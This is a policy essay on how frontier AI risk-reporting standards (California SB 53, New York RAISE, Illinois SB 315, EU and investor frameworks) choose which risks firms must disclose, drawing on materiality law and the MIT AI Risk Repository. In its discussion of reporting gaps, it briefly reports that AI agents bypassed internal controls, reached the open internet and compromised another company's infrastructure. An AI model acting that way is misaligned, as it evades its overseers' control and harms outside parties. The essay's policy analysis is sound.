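# Selecting which frontier AI risks reporting standards should require firms to disclose

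## What risk reporting standards ask of frontier AI firms

A reporting standard for frontier AI is a law, code or voluntary framework that sets out what developers report about the risks of their models, and to whom. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which can write software, answer biology questions and draft contracts, unlike a system built for a single job such as reading X-rays. The European Union and three US states have adopted standards for these developers, and international bodies and non-profits have written voluntary ones.

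Researchers and officials have connected AI with biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, discrimination in hiring, job losses and the escape of a system from its developer's control, and no firm can report usefully on all of these. Each standard therefore includes some risk categories and leaves others out. A risk category is a named group of possible harms or causes of harm, such as cyberattack or loss of control. The mandated list is the set of categories that every covered firm must address, whether or not the firm thinks them important.

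Legislators identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them, because the most advanced models keep changing and a law needs a fixed test. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), or SB 53, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. New York and Illinois use the same threshold, and all three states impose the heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act's computing threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations.

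Only a handful of models meet the American test so far, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, which includes projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Computing power is also a rough proxy for danger. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need separate legislation.

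### What a firm reports, and who reads it

A disclosure is a statement that a firm makes about a risk, usually to the public but sometimes only to a regulator. Disclosures vary widely in depth. For biological weapons, a firm might only name the category as one it takes seriously. It might describe its assessments, such as the results of testing whether a model can instruct a user in making a pandemic pathogen. It might describe mitigations, such as leaving certain papers out of the training data, training the model to refuse, or checking the identity of users who want sensitive capabilities. Or it might report incidents, such as a user breaking the rules to get those capabilities. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists items of all these kinds for biological and cyber risks, and recommends that firms report near misses as well as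 actual harms.

How much detail a firm should disclose depends on who will read it, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen is dangerous to publish. California therefore requires firms to publish some information and send some confidentially to the state. A large developer must publish on its website a safety framework, its general policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. By default every three months, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company. It must report serious incidents to the same office within 15 days, and those reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The firm may redact what it publishes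 to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must then describe what it removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

Separate, older rules govern disclosure to investors. As the broadcaster CNA explained in September 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The rule does not apply to developers whose shares are not publicly traded.

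### The main instruments at the end of 2026

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. It gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each of their models that carries systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

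In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows it closely but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires annual audits starting in 2028, though this text predates the signature.

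The voluntary standards have a broader scope but are not binding. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what 200 of the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge about AI risk, describes reports under that framework as self-attested and unverified. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, civil society groups and academics, has published its *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) as a draft for testing. They explain how a company in any industry can cover AI within the financial and sustainability reports it already writes.

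| Instrument | Who reports | To whom | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office | Signing is voluntary; the AI Act behind the Code is binding |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The public; the Office of Emergency Services | Yes, since January 2026 |
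| New York RAISE Act | As in California | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | The public; the state emergency agency and Attorney General | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
| OECD Hiroshima framework | AI developers and deployers that volunteer | The public, through the OECD | No |
| Partnership on AI draft | Any company that chooses to use it | Investors and other readers of company reports | No |

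The state laws have no federal counterpart. CNA found no broad US duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, though members of Congress have introduced bills that would create one. The state rules are not settled either. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November California published recommendations for further AI safety legislation.

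### Why a standard needs a list

If a standard requires "risk reporting" without specifying what to report, each firm decides what to write about, and firms tend to prefer good news. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 7,800 filings about AI in which companies notify US investors of significant events. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided negative news. This is weaker evidence about frontier firms' risk reporting than it looks. Such filings are often announcements, so some positivity is to be expected, and there are so few frontier developers that very few of the filings can have come from them.

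Frontier developers have disclosed a good deal voluntarily. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. But voluntary reports can be hard to compare. If one firm reports on cyberattacks and another on persuasion, a reader cannot tell which firm is more careful. The California Legislature gave a similar reason for making reports compulsory, saying that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

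The opposite mistake is to require everything. Kolt and colleagues warn that developers may lack the resources to collect and document what a reporting scheme requires, and that a legal duty to disclose test results may discourage some firms from testing rigorously. Partnership on AI advises companies to disregard any requirement that yields no important information, because long disclosures obscure the information that matters. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, also argues that channels for reporting risk must be "precisely scoped". Its preference is unsurprising, since its members would have to meet the requirements, but Partnership on AI urges similar caution after consulting investors and civil society groups as well as companies.

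Another worry is that a short list will lead firms to stop looking at the risks it omits. Direct evidence for this is hard to get, but there is an observable gap in the duty to disclose. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its AI agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI company. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape that damages only computers is reportable only if the damage meets the law's definition of catastrophic, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed the episode, but another firm with a less conspicuous escape might reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

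### The climate precedent

Climate reporting faced the same problem earlier. According to Saeri and colleagues, companies at first reported emissions and climate risks in inconsistent formats and language, while researchers and intermediary organisations collected the reports and measured the gaps in them. In 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), set up by the international Financial Stability Board, issued a common set of recommendations. This gave regulators comparable reports and a shared vocabulary to build on, and mandatory international standards now incorporate the framework. Saeri and colleagues consider AI reporting to be at the very beginning of this process.

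They also cite Downar and colleagues (2021) on the effect of making disclosure mandatory. That study examined the United Kingdom's requirement that listed companies state their emissions in their annual reports. Those companies later cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers. The comparison matters because emissions might have been falling everywhere.

The UK rule came in during 2013, before the TCFD existed, so the 8 per cent result is evidence for mandates but little evidence either way on the value of developing a common framework first. Emissions are also unusually easy to report, because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same in every annual report, and investors, campaigners and the firm's own managers can all see whether the total fell. There is no comparable measure for loss of control or help with weapons, so whether reporting on them changes a firm's conduct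 probably depends much more on how precisely the standard describes what to report.

Early signs suggest that AI mandates affect at least the documents firms publish. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as the US and EU deadlines approached. These frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, properly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions.

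### An early proposal for the content of reports

President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to provide the US government with "information, reports, or records" about training certain models but did not specify what these had to contain. Soon after the order was issued, Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed a fuller scheme. They said reporting should make government and industry aware of new risks, push developers towards safer practice, and give policymakers enough insight into the technology to regulate it.

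Kolt and colleagues sort information by what sharing it would reveal. Details of training runs, model architecture, data and planned applications go only to government, because competitors could exploit them. Test results, incidents, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards also go to other developers and to independent experts in fields such as biosecurity. Developers receive this shared information only if they contribute their own, which gives them a reason to join and prevents free riding. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that some information is hard to sort. For example, an account of the latest alignment technique (a method for making a model behave as its developers intend) describes both a safeguard and a capability, so it is unclear who should get it.

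Kolt and colleagues expect firms to be reluctant to report, because they will worry about leaked trade secrets, bad publicity, lawsuits, and competitors who avoid all three by not taking part. To counter this, they suggest removing firms' names from reports that other developers will read, and taking deposits that each firm recovers gradually as long as it takes part in good faith. If reporting becomes a legal duty, they would also protect firms from liability for what they report and penalize misreporting. The scheme also relies on government offices that can understand the reports and keep them secret. Kolt and colleagues say most governments would have to build this capacity.

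Unlike the laws that came after it, the proposal does not include the general public among the recipients of firms' reports. SB 53, for example, has the firm publish on its own website first and send only some matters to the state in confidence. The proposal also identifies risks by example. Its central table lists deception, manipulation, cyber and biological capabilities, weapons development, long-term planning, power-seeking and "other dangerous capabilities". Discrimination and job losses are not in the table, and Kolt and colleagues offer no test for deciding whether they should be. They worked out what a firm might report about a given risk and who should read it, but left the choice of risks mostly open.

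### The steps of selection

Choosing which risks firms must disclose takes several decisions, and their order matters because each narrows the next. Standard setters first decide who the reports are for, since an investor and a public health agency will consider different facts important. They then gather candidate risks, perhaps starting with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that organises the contents of 74 earlier frameworks into 24 risks. Next, they set a threshold of harm and keep only the risks severe enough to meet it.

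Many of the remaining risks have no record of past incidents to count. Standard-setters may therefore ask a panel of experts how likely and how severe each risk is, and they then need some idea of whether a different panel would have answered differently. Firms, civil society groups and lawmakers comment on the draft list and try to change it. Comparing the list with what firms already disclose shows how much a requirement would add. Standard-setters then word the disclosure duty and set a procedure for revising it as the models change.

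Legislators can also select risks by copying another state's definition. The New York and Illinois texts define catastrophic risk in almost the same words as California's, so those two states adopted California's selection of risks.

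## Deciding who the report is for and what counts as material

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model gives users real help in making a pathogen. A public health agency would want the result quickly and in detail. A shareholder would have little use for the test scores, but would want to know whether the result might delay the product, bring lawsuits or drive away customers. Whether the result belongs in a report, and in what form, depends on which of them the report is for.

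Accountants and lawyers call information "material" when it is important enough that a report must include it. Allison-Hope and Wallace explain in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (2026) that formal reporting standards treat a fact as material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably change what a report's main users decide. Wallace runs corporate governance work at Partnership on AI, Allison-Hope is a consultant to the organisation, and both come from sustainability reporting. They doubt that a single report can satisfy every reader. The table shows what they say each audience decides, alongside how much that audience uses each document, as rated in Partnership on AI's draft recommendations. The last column covers system cards, in which developers describe how a model works, how it performed in tests and where it fails.

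| Reader | Decision | Information needed | Documents used most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Where to put capital | Risks and opportunities for the firm's finances | Securities filings; European sustainability statements |
| Governments and regulators | What policy to make and how to enforce it | Effects on society and the economy; compliance | Securities filings; European sustainability statements; system cards; reports required by specific laws; incident reports |
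| Civil society | What to campaign for | Effects on people, society and the environment | European sustainability statements; voluntary sustainability and AI reports; transparency reports |
| Safety researchers | How to make AI safer and more secure | Test results, failures and limitations | System cards; transparency reports; incident reports |

These ratings are a general judgement and aren't based on a survey of readers. For example, Partnership on AI rates incident reports as of limited use to investors and civil society. That may be right for reports about a faulty chatbot, but both groups would probably read about an escape like the one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026.

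### The investor's test

Under financial materiality, a firm must disclose information that could influence investors' decisions. The American test comes from two Supreme Court cases. *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) concerned what a company told its shareholders before they voted on selling its assets. The Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact would have significantly altered the total mix of information available. The Court rejected a looser test covering anything a shareholder *might* find important, because managers afraid of lawsuits would then bury shareholders in trivia.

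*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended this test to people buying and selling shares. Basic had publicly denied that it was negotiating a merger while it was in talks with another company, and shareholders who sold after the denials sued. The Court rejected the company's argument that merger talks were immaterial until the two sides had agreed on price and structure. It held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on the event's probability weighed against its magnitude, in light of the company's activity as a whole. Because a merger can end a small company's separate existence, talks about one can be material even when the merger is still unlikely.

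By the same reasoning, an AI catastrophe can be material even if it is unlikely. But the Court added that silence is misleading only if the law imposes a duty to disclose. One such duty applies to companies listed in the United States. Their annual report, the 10-K, must describe the most significant risks to the company or its securities (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, 2025).

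The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes disclosure standards for investors worldwide, defines the relevant risks more narrowly. Under its general standard, IFRS S1, a company reports sustainability-related risks and opportunities that could reasonably affect its cash flows, its access to finance or its cost of capital over the short, medium or long term. Harm to people outside the company counts only if it could reasonably affect the company in one of these ways.

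### Tests that count harm to other people

Under impact materiality, a firm must disclose information about its significant effects on people or the environment. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), an independent standards organisation, uses this test. Its standards cover a company's most significant impacts on the economy, the environment and people, including their human rights, whether or not shareholders lose money.

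Firms that apply an impact test need a way to rank very different harms. Partnership on AI's draft gives the usual criteria: how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, whether it is reversible, and how likely it is. Investors weigh probability against magnitude, but GRI's guidance puts severity ahead of likelihood when a firm assesses possible harm to human rights. Under that guidance, a firm could not properly dismiss a mass-casualty event because it thought the event improbable.

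Under double materiality, a topic is material if it meets either of the two tests. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) use this rule and kept it when they were simplified in 2025 and 2026, according to EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting*. The simplification changed how firms apply the rule. EFRAG, the non-profit body that advises the European Commission on reporting standards, proposed cutting the mandatory items of information by 61 per cent and telling companies that they were "not required" to report immaterial information. Under the stricter final text, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), companies "shall not" report immaterial information, apart from defined exceptions.

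The Commission also added a provision stressing that companies can work from the top down, judging a subject as a whole, generally without assessing each impact or risk separately. They may also leave out some information if disclosing it would seriously harm their commercial position. The revised rules apply to financial years from 2027, and companies may use them a year early.

These changes should make sustainability reports shorter and easier to read, but they fit rare AI risks less well. A developer could judge "AI safety" from the top down, conclude that its ordinary safeguards were adequate, and never separately assess the small chance of a disaster. If it then decided that the disaster was immaterial, the rules would require it to leave the subject out. EFRAG estimated that the companies covered would save an average of 34 per cent in reporting costs over five years, but it found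 the benefits to readers hard to quantify and assessed them mainly in words. Its estimates predate the Commission's changes.

### A worked example

An invented case shows how much the tests can differ. A developer has annual revenue of $40 billion. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance that its model causes an accident doing $200 billion of harm, mostly to people with no connection to the firm. The firm's assets and insurance could cover at most $20 billion of that harm.

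The firm's expected loss is 1 per cent of $20 billion, or $200 million a year, which is 0.5 per cent of its revenue. Society's expected loss is 1 per cent of $200 billion, or $2 billion a year. An accountant looking for large items might well leave out the firm's expected loss, even though few public officials would ignore the expected loss to society.

The gap widens as the accident gets worse, because the firm cannot pay more than it has.

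| | Accident doing $200 billion of harm | Accident doing $2 trillion of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Most the firm could pay | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Firm's expected yearly loss | $200 million | $200 million |
| Firm's expected loss as a share of revenue | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Society's expected yearly loss | $2 billion | $20 billion |

Once harm is large enough to bankrupt a firm, any further harm doesn't add to its investors' losses. An investor-based test of materiality is therefore least sensitive to the events that a standard on catastrophic risk is meant to cover.

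Still, the firm could not safely conclude that the accident was immaterial. *Basic* calls for weighing probability against magnitude, and expected loss is only one way to do that. A payment of $20 billion is half a year's revenue and might destroy the company. If the odds stayed the same, the chance of at least one such accident in ten years would be nearly 10 per cent. The comparison also depends on what the expected loss is measured against. If the firm made a profit of $4 billion, the same expected loss of $200 million would be 5 per cent of profit. A reasonable shareholder could find any of these facts important. But the firm's managers make the first judgement, using a probability nobody can verify, and under the investor test they can make a respectable argument for not disclosing the risk.

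### How harm to outsiders reaches investors

Partnership on AI replies that the two tests are interconnected, because a company's ability to make money over time depends on its relations with people, society and natural resources. Allison-Hope and Wallace give the example of data centres, where local opposition and possible regulation quickly became threats to the AI business itself.

Public reaction can greatly increase the expected loss in the invented example. Suppose that after the accident, regulators shut the firm's products down and customers leave, costing it a further $40 billion. Its total loss is then $60 billion and its expected loss is $600 million a year, or 1.5 per cent of revenue. A near miss could matter even more. If there were a 10 per cent yearly chance of an alarming incident that hurt nobody but led regulators to suspend the product, at a cost of $10 billion, the expected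 loss would be $1 billion a year, five times the original figure.

A pension fund that holds shares across the whole market also has a financial reason to want the risk disclosed. It would bear part of the $180 billion that the developer cannot pay, through its holdings in the hospitals, insurers and manufacturers that the accident damaged. But the legal tests concern a shareholder's decision about a particular company, and a court might not count losses elsewhere in the portfolio.

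The reply shows that catastrophic risk can be material to investors, but it does less to show that investor reports would inform the public. Under this reasoning, a firm reports a danger because somebody may make it pay, so it would naturally describe the lawsuit or the new regulation. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that legal and competitive risks were the AI risks companies mentioned most often in their 10-K filings. Disclosure would also depend on the strength of the law. If a legislature capped developers' liability at $1 billion, investors would have less reason to hear about a danger even though the public still faced the same risk.

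### How standard-setters choose topics for an industry

Standard-setters help firms by publishing topics for each industry, because a materiality test does not identify which subjects to examine. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) created 77 industry standards, each with a short set of topics and measures. Its staff first gathered evidence that a topic interested investors and affected companies' finances. Working groups of companies, investors and other specialists then reviewed the proposed topics, the public commented, and a board voted.

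The ISSB now maintains these standards and is revising them in stages, starting with 12 industries it chose in July 2024. In July 2025 it published draft amendments to the standards for nine of them, with smaller changes to 41 others, and took comments until the end of November, according to ISSB's *Enhancing the SASB Standards*. A draft for the other three industries followed in March 2026. Staff analyse the comments on each draft before the board votes on a final text. BDO's *ISSB February 2026 meeting update* (2026) gives a comment period of 120 days, with amendments taking effect 12 to 18 months after the board issues them.

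AI came up in July 2026, when the board had to decide what to revise next. A staff paper, ISSB's *Priorities for the next phase of SASB enhancements* (2026), offered three options. The board could revise all six standards for technology and communications companies. It could take one or more subjects, of which AI was a candidate, and address them in every industry where investors would benefit. Or it could review the industry descriptions and topics across all 77 standards without changing the measures.

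The staff recommended the technology sector because members of the board's investor advisory group had named it as a priority in surveys and informal discussions, and because it made up 38 per cent of a large global share index by value. Staff also expected more useful comments if they consulted one sector at a time. They acknowledged one drawback: 20 companies account for 74 per cent of the sector's value in the index, and 16 of them are American. To address this, they planned to seek views from many countries during the consultation.

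All 12 ISSB members agreed in July on which standards to revise (ISSB, 2026). The board is not always unanimous. In February 2026, nine of the 12 supported a decision on ISSB guidance about nature and climate (ISSB, 2026). The July vote did not cover whether AI should become a topic or which AI risks investors need to hear about. Staff will now draft amendments, and if the board keeps to its recent intervals, a new AI topic is unlikely to take effect before late 2028. At first, it would apply to technology companies but not to the banks and hospitals that use their models.

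GRI's standards for particular sectors, such as coal or mining, go through a similar process. A working group with members from business, labour, investment and civil society helps develop the list of likely topics, the public comments on a draft, and GRI's standards board votes. Each company then reviews its activities and business relationships, identifies actual and possible impacts, assesses how significant they are, and reports the most significant. The company uses the sector list to identify topics to consider, but decides for itself whether each one is material.

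European standard-setters consult more parties about topics. For the recent revision, EFRAG called for evidence in April 2025, interviewed companies, studied their reports for 2024, ran two field tests and held a two-month public consultation. The Commission then consulted member states and EU bodies, including the central bank and the fundamental rights agency, and received 453 responses to a further public consultation in 2026. Much of this work aimed to simplify existing requirements, and the revised standards contain no separate AI topic.

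GRI's standards and the existing SASB Standards also have no dedicated AI topic, according to Partnership on AI. A company that considers AI material must still report it, either as a separate topic or under an existing heading such as its workforce. Without a dedicated topic, the company has no prepared list to work from, and two companies with the same exposure may describe it under different headings.

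### Partnership on AI's draft

Partnership on AI published its draft in July 2026 to fill this gap without writing another standard. The announcement, *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI*, points to the stock-market listings of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that investors are struggling to put a value on how AI will affect a business.

The draft follows the four headings common to existing standards. Under governance, a company would explain which directors oversee AI, what expertise they have and whether executives' performance reviews reflect AI failures. Under strategy, it would describe effects on its finances, workers, human rights and the environment. It would also consider what share of revenue comes from high-risk uses, such as defence, hiring decisions or mental health advice, and how its contracts divide liability with suppliers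 and customers. Under management, it would explain how it finds and ranks problems and what triggers the board's attention. The last heading covers measures and targets, though Partnership on AI concedes that many AI effects do not suit numerical measurement.

The draft has no materiality test of its own. Companies use whichever definition already applies to them, so the same facts could produce different reports. A developer reporting under the ISSB's standards would describe the hypothetical accident if it threatened the firm's prospects, while under GRI's standards the harm to other people would be enough reason to describe it. Relying on existing definitions makes the draft easy to adopt, but it limits the comparability that Partnership on AI wants.

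The vocabulary can also mislead readers from AI safety. In the draft, as in the standards it builds on, "risks" are threats to the company's cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital, and effects on people and the environment are "impacts". If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, the deaths would be an impact and the resulting lawsuits would be a risk. The draft includes impacts, AI incidents and business relationships that affect national security, but it does not name biological weapons or loss of control. A frontier developer would have to decide for itself that they belonged in the report.

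### The SEC committee's advice

The Investor Advisory Committee of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recommends policy but cannot make rules. On 4 December 2025 it adopted a recommendation on AI disclosure. The SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025) record 14 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions.

Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the three parts of the recommendation. Companies that issue securities would define what they mean by "artificial intelligence". They would disclose whether the board or one of its committees oversees the use of AI. If the information is material, they would also report separately on how AI affects their internal operations, including layoffs, retraining and cybersecurity, and how it affects their products and customers. These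 disclosures would go into existing sections of company filings, after a transition of up to a year.

Two SEC commissioners and the chairman raised objections the same day. The chairman, Atkins (2025), argued in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* that existing rules already require companies to tell investors about any material effect of AI, and he did not want a new requirement for every "new thing" that affects business. In March 2026, according to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026), he restated the reasonable-shareholder test and said that checklists were no substitute for it.

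The committee, however, cited a source in which 60 per cent of S&P 500 companies regarded AI as a material risk, but only 40 per cent provided AI-related disclosures. If both figures are right and use comparable definitions, some companies are not disclosing a risk they consider material. But those companies would be breaking existing rules, which the SEC could enforce.

Peirce (2025), in *Iceboxes And Soapboxes*, questioned whether inconsistent disclosure is a problem, arguing that a new company with a handful of employees uses AI differently from a multinational, so their reports ought to differ. This is a fair point about differences in exposure, but a reader cannot compare two companies that mean different things by AI. One of the committee's suggestions was to let each company supply its own definition, which would leave that problem in place.

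Peirce worried that requiring disclosure of board oversight would push companies to create committees they did not need. The securities-law blog freewritings.law predicted that almost no company would admit having no oversight and most would offer generic language instead. It also reported Commissioner Uyeda's concern that companies may find it hard to separate the effects of AI from those of ordinary business. Experience with cybersecurity disclosure gives the critics some support. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, companies wrote more about cyber risk after the SEC issued guidance, but researchers still disagree about whether the disclosures improved.

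Only the committee's third item was limited to material information. Peirce's legal objection was that the SEC has no authority to require companies to disclose immaterial information unless Congress directs it to. On that view, the SEC could not decide on its own to make developers report a danger to the public simply because it was grave, but Congress could direct it to require such reports. In 2010 Congress directed the SEC to make listed companies report on their use of certain minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbours, with the aim of reducing violence there.

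### Investors and the public as readers of frontier reports

Even if the SEC adopted the committee's advice in full, companies would disclose little about catastrophic risk. The advice concerns how companies in general use AI, so a developer could comply by describing layoffs, cybersecurity and new products. It would also exclude unlisted developers, as the SEC's rule on cybersecurity incidents does. Strauss and colleagues point out that large firms can now avoid public disclosure by raising private capital through special-purpose vehicles, whereas Google and Facebook eventually grew too big to stay private.

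Strauss and colleagues nonetheless prefer to start from material economic effects and object to what they call arbitrary technical thresholds. They argue that legislators, courts and investors already understand effects on a company's operations, customers and finances, but not abstract measures of AI capability. This is a good reason to use investor filings for matters such as liability, insurance and the board's responsibilities, but a weaker reason to let investors' interests determine the list of catastrophic risks, because economic effects become visible late. A model that could help someone make a weapon may not affect the firm's customers or results until somebody uses it that way.

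Reports under California's SB 53 are for the public and the state. The statute defines the risks developers must address, whether or not a reasonable shareholder would care about them. Atkins's complaint about checklists applies to such a law, since legislators may list the wrong risks or fail to update the list. But a checklist guards against the error in the worked example, where a firm leaves out a danger because other people would suffer most of the harm.

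A report written for the public could still have a long list of risks to cover. A standard-setter applying GRI's test to frontier AI would have grounds to include discrimination, job losses and water use alongside pandemics and cyberattacks, because each can be a significant impact.

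## Drawing up the list of candidate risks

Once standard-setters know who will read the reports, they need a list of risks to choose from. They can find candidates in existing law, records of past incidents, reports by expert bodies and literature reviews.

Incident records show which harms are possible. Samsung employees, for example, leaked confidential material by using ChatGPT to help with their code. But many AI risks have not yet materialised, as Saeri and colleagues point out in their study of company disclosures, and the systems change too quickly for past incidents to be a good guide to future harm. A list built only from incidents would include leaks and fraud long before it included an engineered pandemic. Existing law supplies categories that legislators have already debated. Borrowing them keeps reports consistent between jurisdictions but also repeats any omissions in the original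 law.

Literature reviews and expert reports can include harms that have not happened yet. The largest such review is the MIT AI Risk Repository.

### Building the Repository

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects and combines general classifications of AI risk. The current version holds 1,725 entries from 74 documents. The team's searches found 17,288 records, which software ranked by likely relevance so that two reviewers could stop before reading them all. They screened 7,945 records, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts and members of the public later suggested 122 more documents, of which 31 qualified.

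The software's first model ranked one of four papers that the team already considered essential several thousand places down the queue, though a second model found it almost at once. The team's rules about what to include probably matter more. The rules excluded documents in languages other than English and documents about a single industry or a single kind of risk, so a detailed paper on AI and pandemics would not qualify. As a result, the Repository covers many subjects but is a poor source of fine distinctions within any one of them.

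Five team members copied out each document's categories and subcategories in the original wording, so some risks appear more than once among the 1,725 entries. If 40 documents mention discrimination, for example, it has at least 40 entries.

To merge the entries, the team began with an existing classification of risks from language models, which had six broad areas. One researcher sorted 100 entries into it, and the team changed the categories where entries did not fit. He then sorted another 100, and finally the 577 that remained at the time, with revisions after each round. The original scheme had no good place for failures of the AI system itself or for competition between developers, so the team added both. The result has seven domains:

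- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These domains contain 24 subdomains, which later studies treat as 24 risks. One person assigned each entry to the best-fitting subdomain and discussed some cases with the team. About 87 per cent of entries fitted a subdomain. The others were too vague or did not describe a risk. For example, one read "Governance - Regulation", with no explanation of how regulation was a danger. Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way.

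The Repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is, and the number of documents that mention a risk is a bad substitute. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) judged dangerous capabilities and competition between developers to be among the most severe risks, but these appear in 26 and 21 per cent of documents, compared with 63 per cent for unfair discrimination. The survey used the Delphi method, in which anonymous experts answer in several rounds and see one another's reasons.

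Counting entries is even worse than counting documents. Risks from AI systems interacting with one another appear in 7 per cent of documents and false information in 37 per cent, but each accounts for about 3 per cent of entries, because the few documents that cover interacting systems divide the subject much more finely.

The Repository is still a better starting point than any single framework. The median document covers only eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covers them all.

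### The International AI Safety Report's headings

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley commissioned a series of reports on the risks of general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and had full discretion over its content. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's report aims to summarise evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations. Its headings were therefore not written as a list of what firms should disclose.

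Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* defines the report's three groups of risks as deliberate misuse, malfunctions, and "systemic" risks, meaning broad harm to society from widespread use. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense that includes some kinds of misuse. The eight headings below come from IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and their matches with the Repository are approximate.

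| Heading in the 2026 report | Closest category in the Repository | Share of the Repository's documents that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal activity | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 37% |
| Influence and manipulation | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% |
| Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% |
| Biological and chemical risks | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% |
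| Reliability | Lack of capability or robustness | 56% |
| Loss of control | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals | 49% |
| Labour market impacts | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 44% |
| Human autonomy | Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% |

The eight headings match seven of the Repository's 24 categories, because the Repository puts cyberattacks and biological weapons in one category. Discrimination, privacy, power centralisation and environmental harm are among the 17 categories without a close match. The report may still discuss them under other headings.

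The Repository also includes a document listed as "Bengio (2025)", apparently the previous edition of the same report. Slattery and colleagues found 11 of their categories in it, including all four of those subjects. The subjects did not become less dangerous in a year, but the headings in expert reports change with the evidence and the writers' interests. A standard-setter who relied only on the latest edition could therefore lose several candidates without deciding to drop them.

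### How finely to divide

The number of categories can change which risk ranks first. In the Delphi study, each expert chose three of the 24 risks as top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of experts. Power centralisation, the concentration of power in those who control advanced AI, ranked second with 23.5 per cent.

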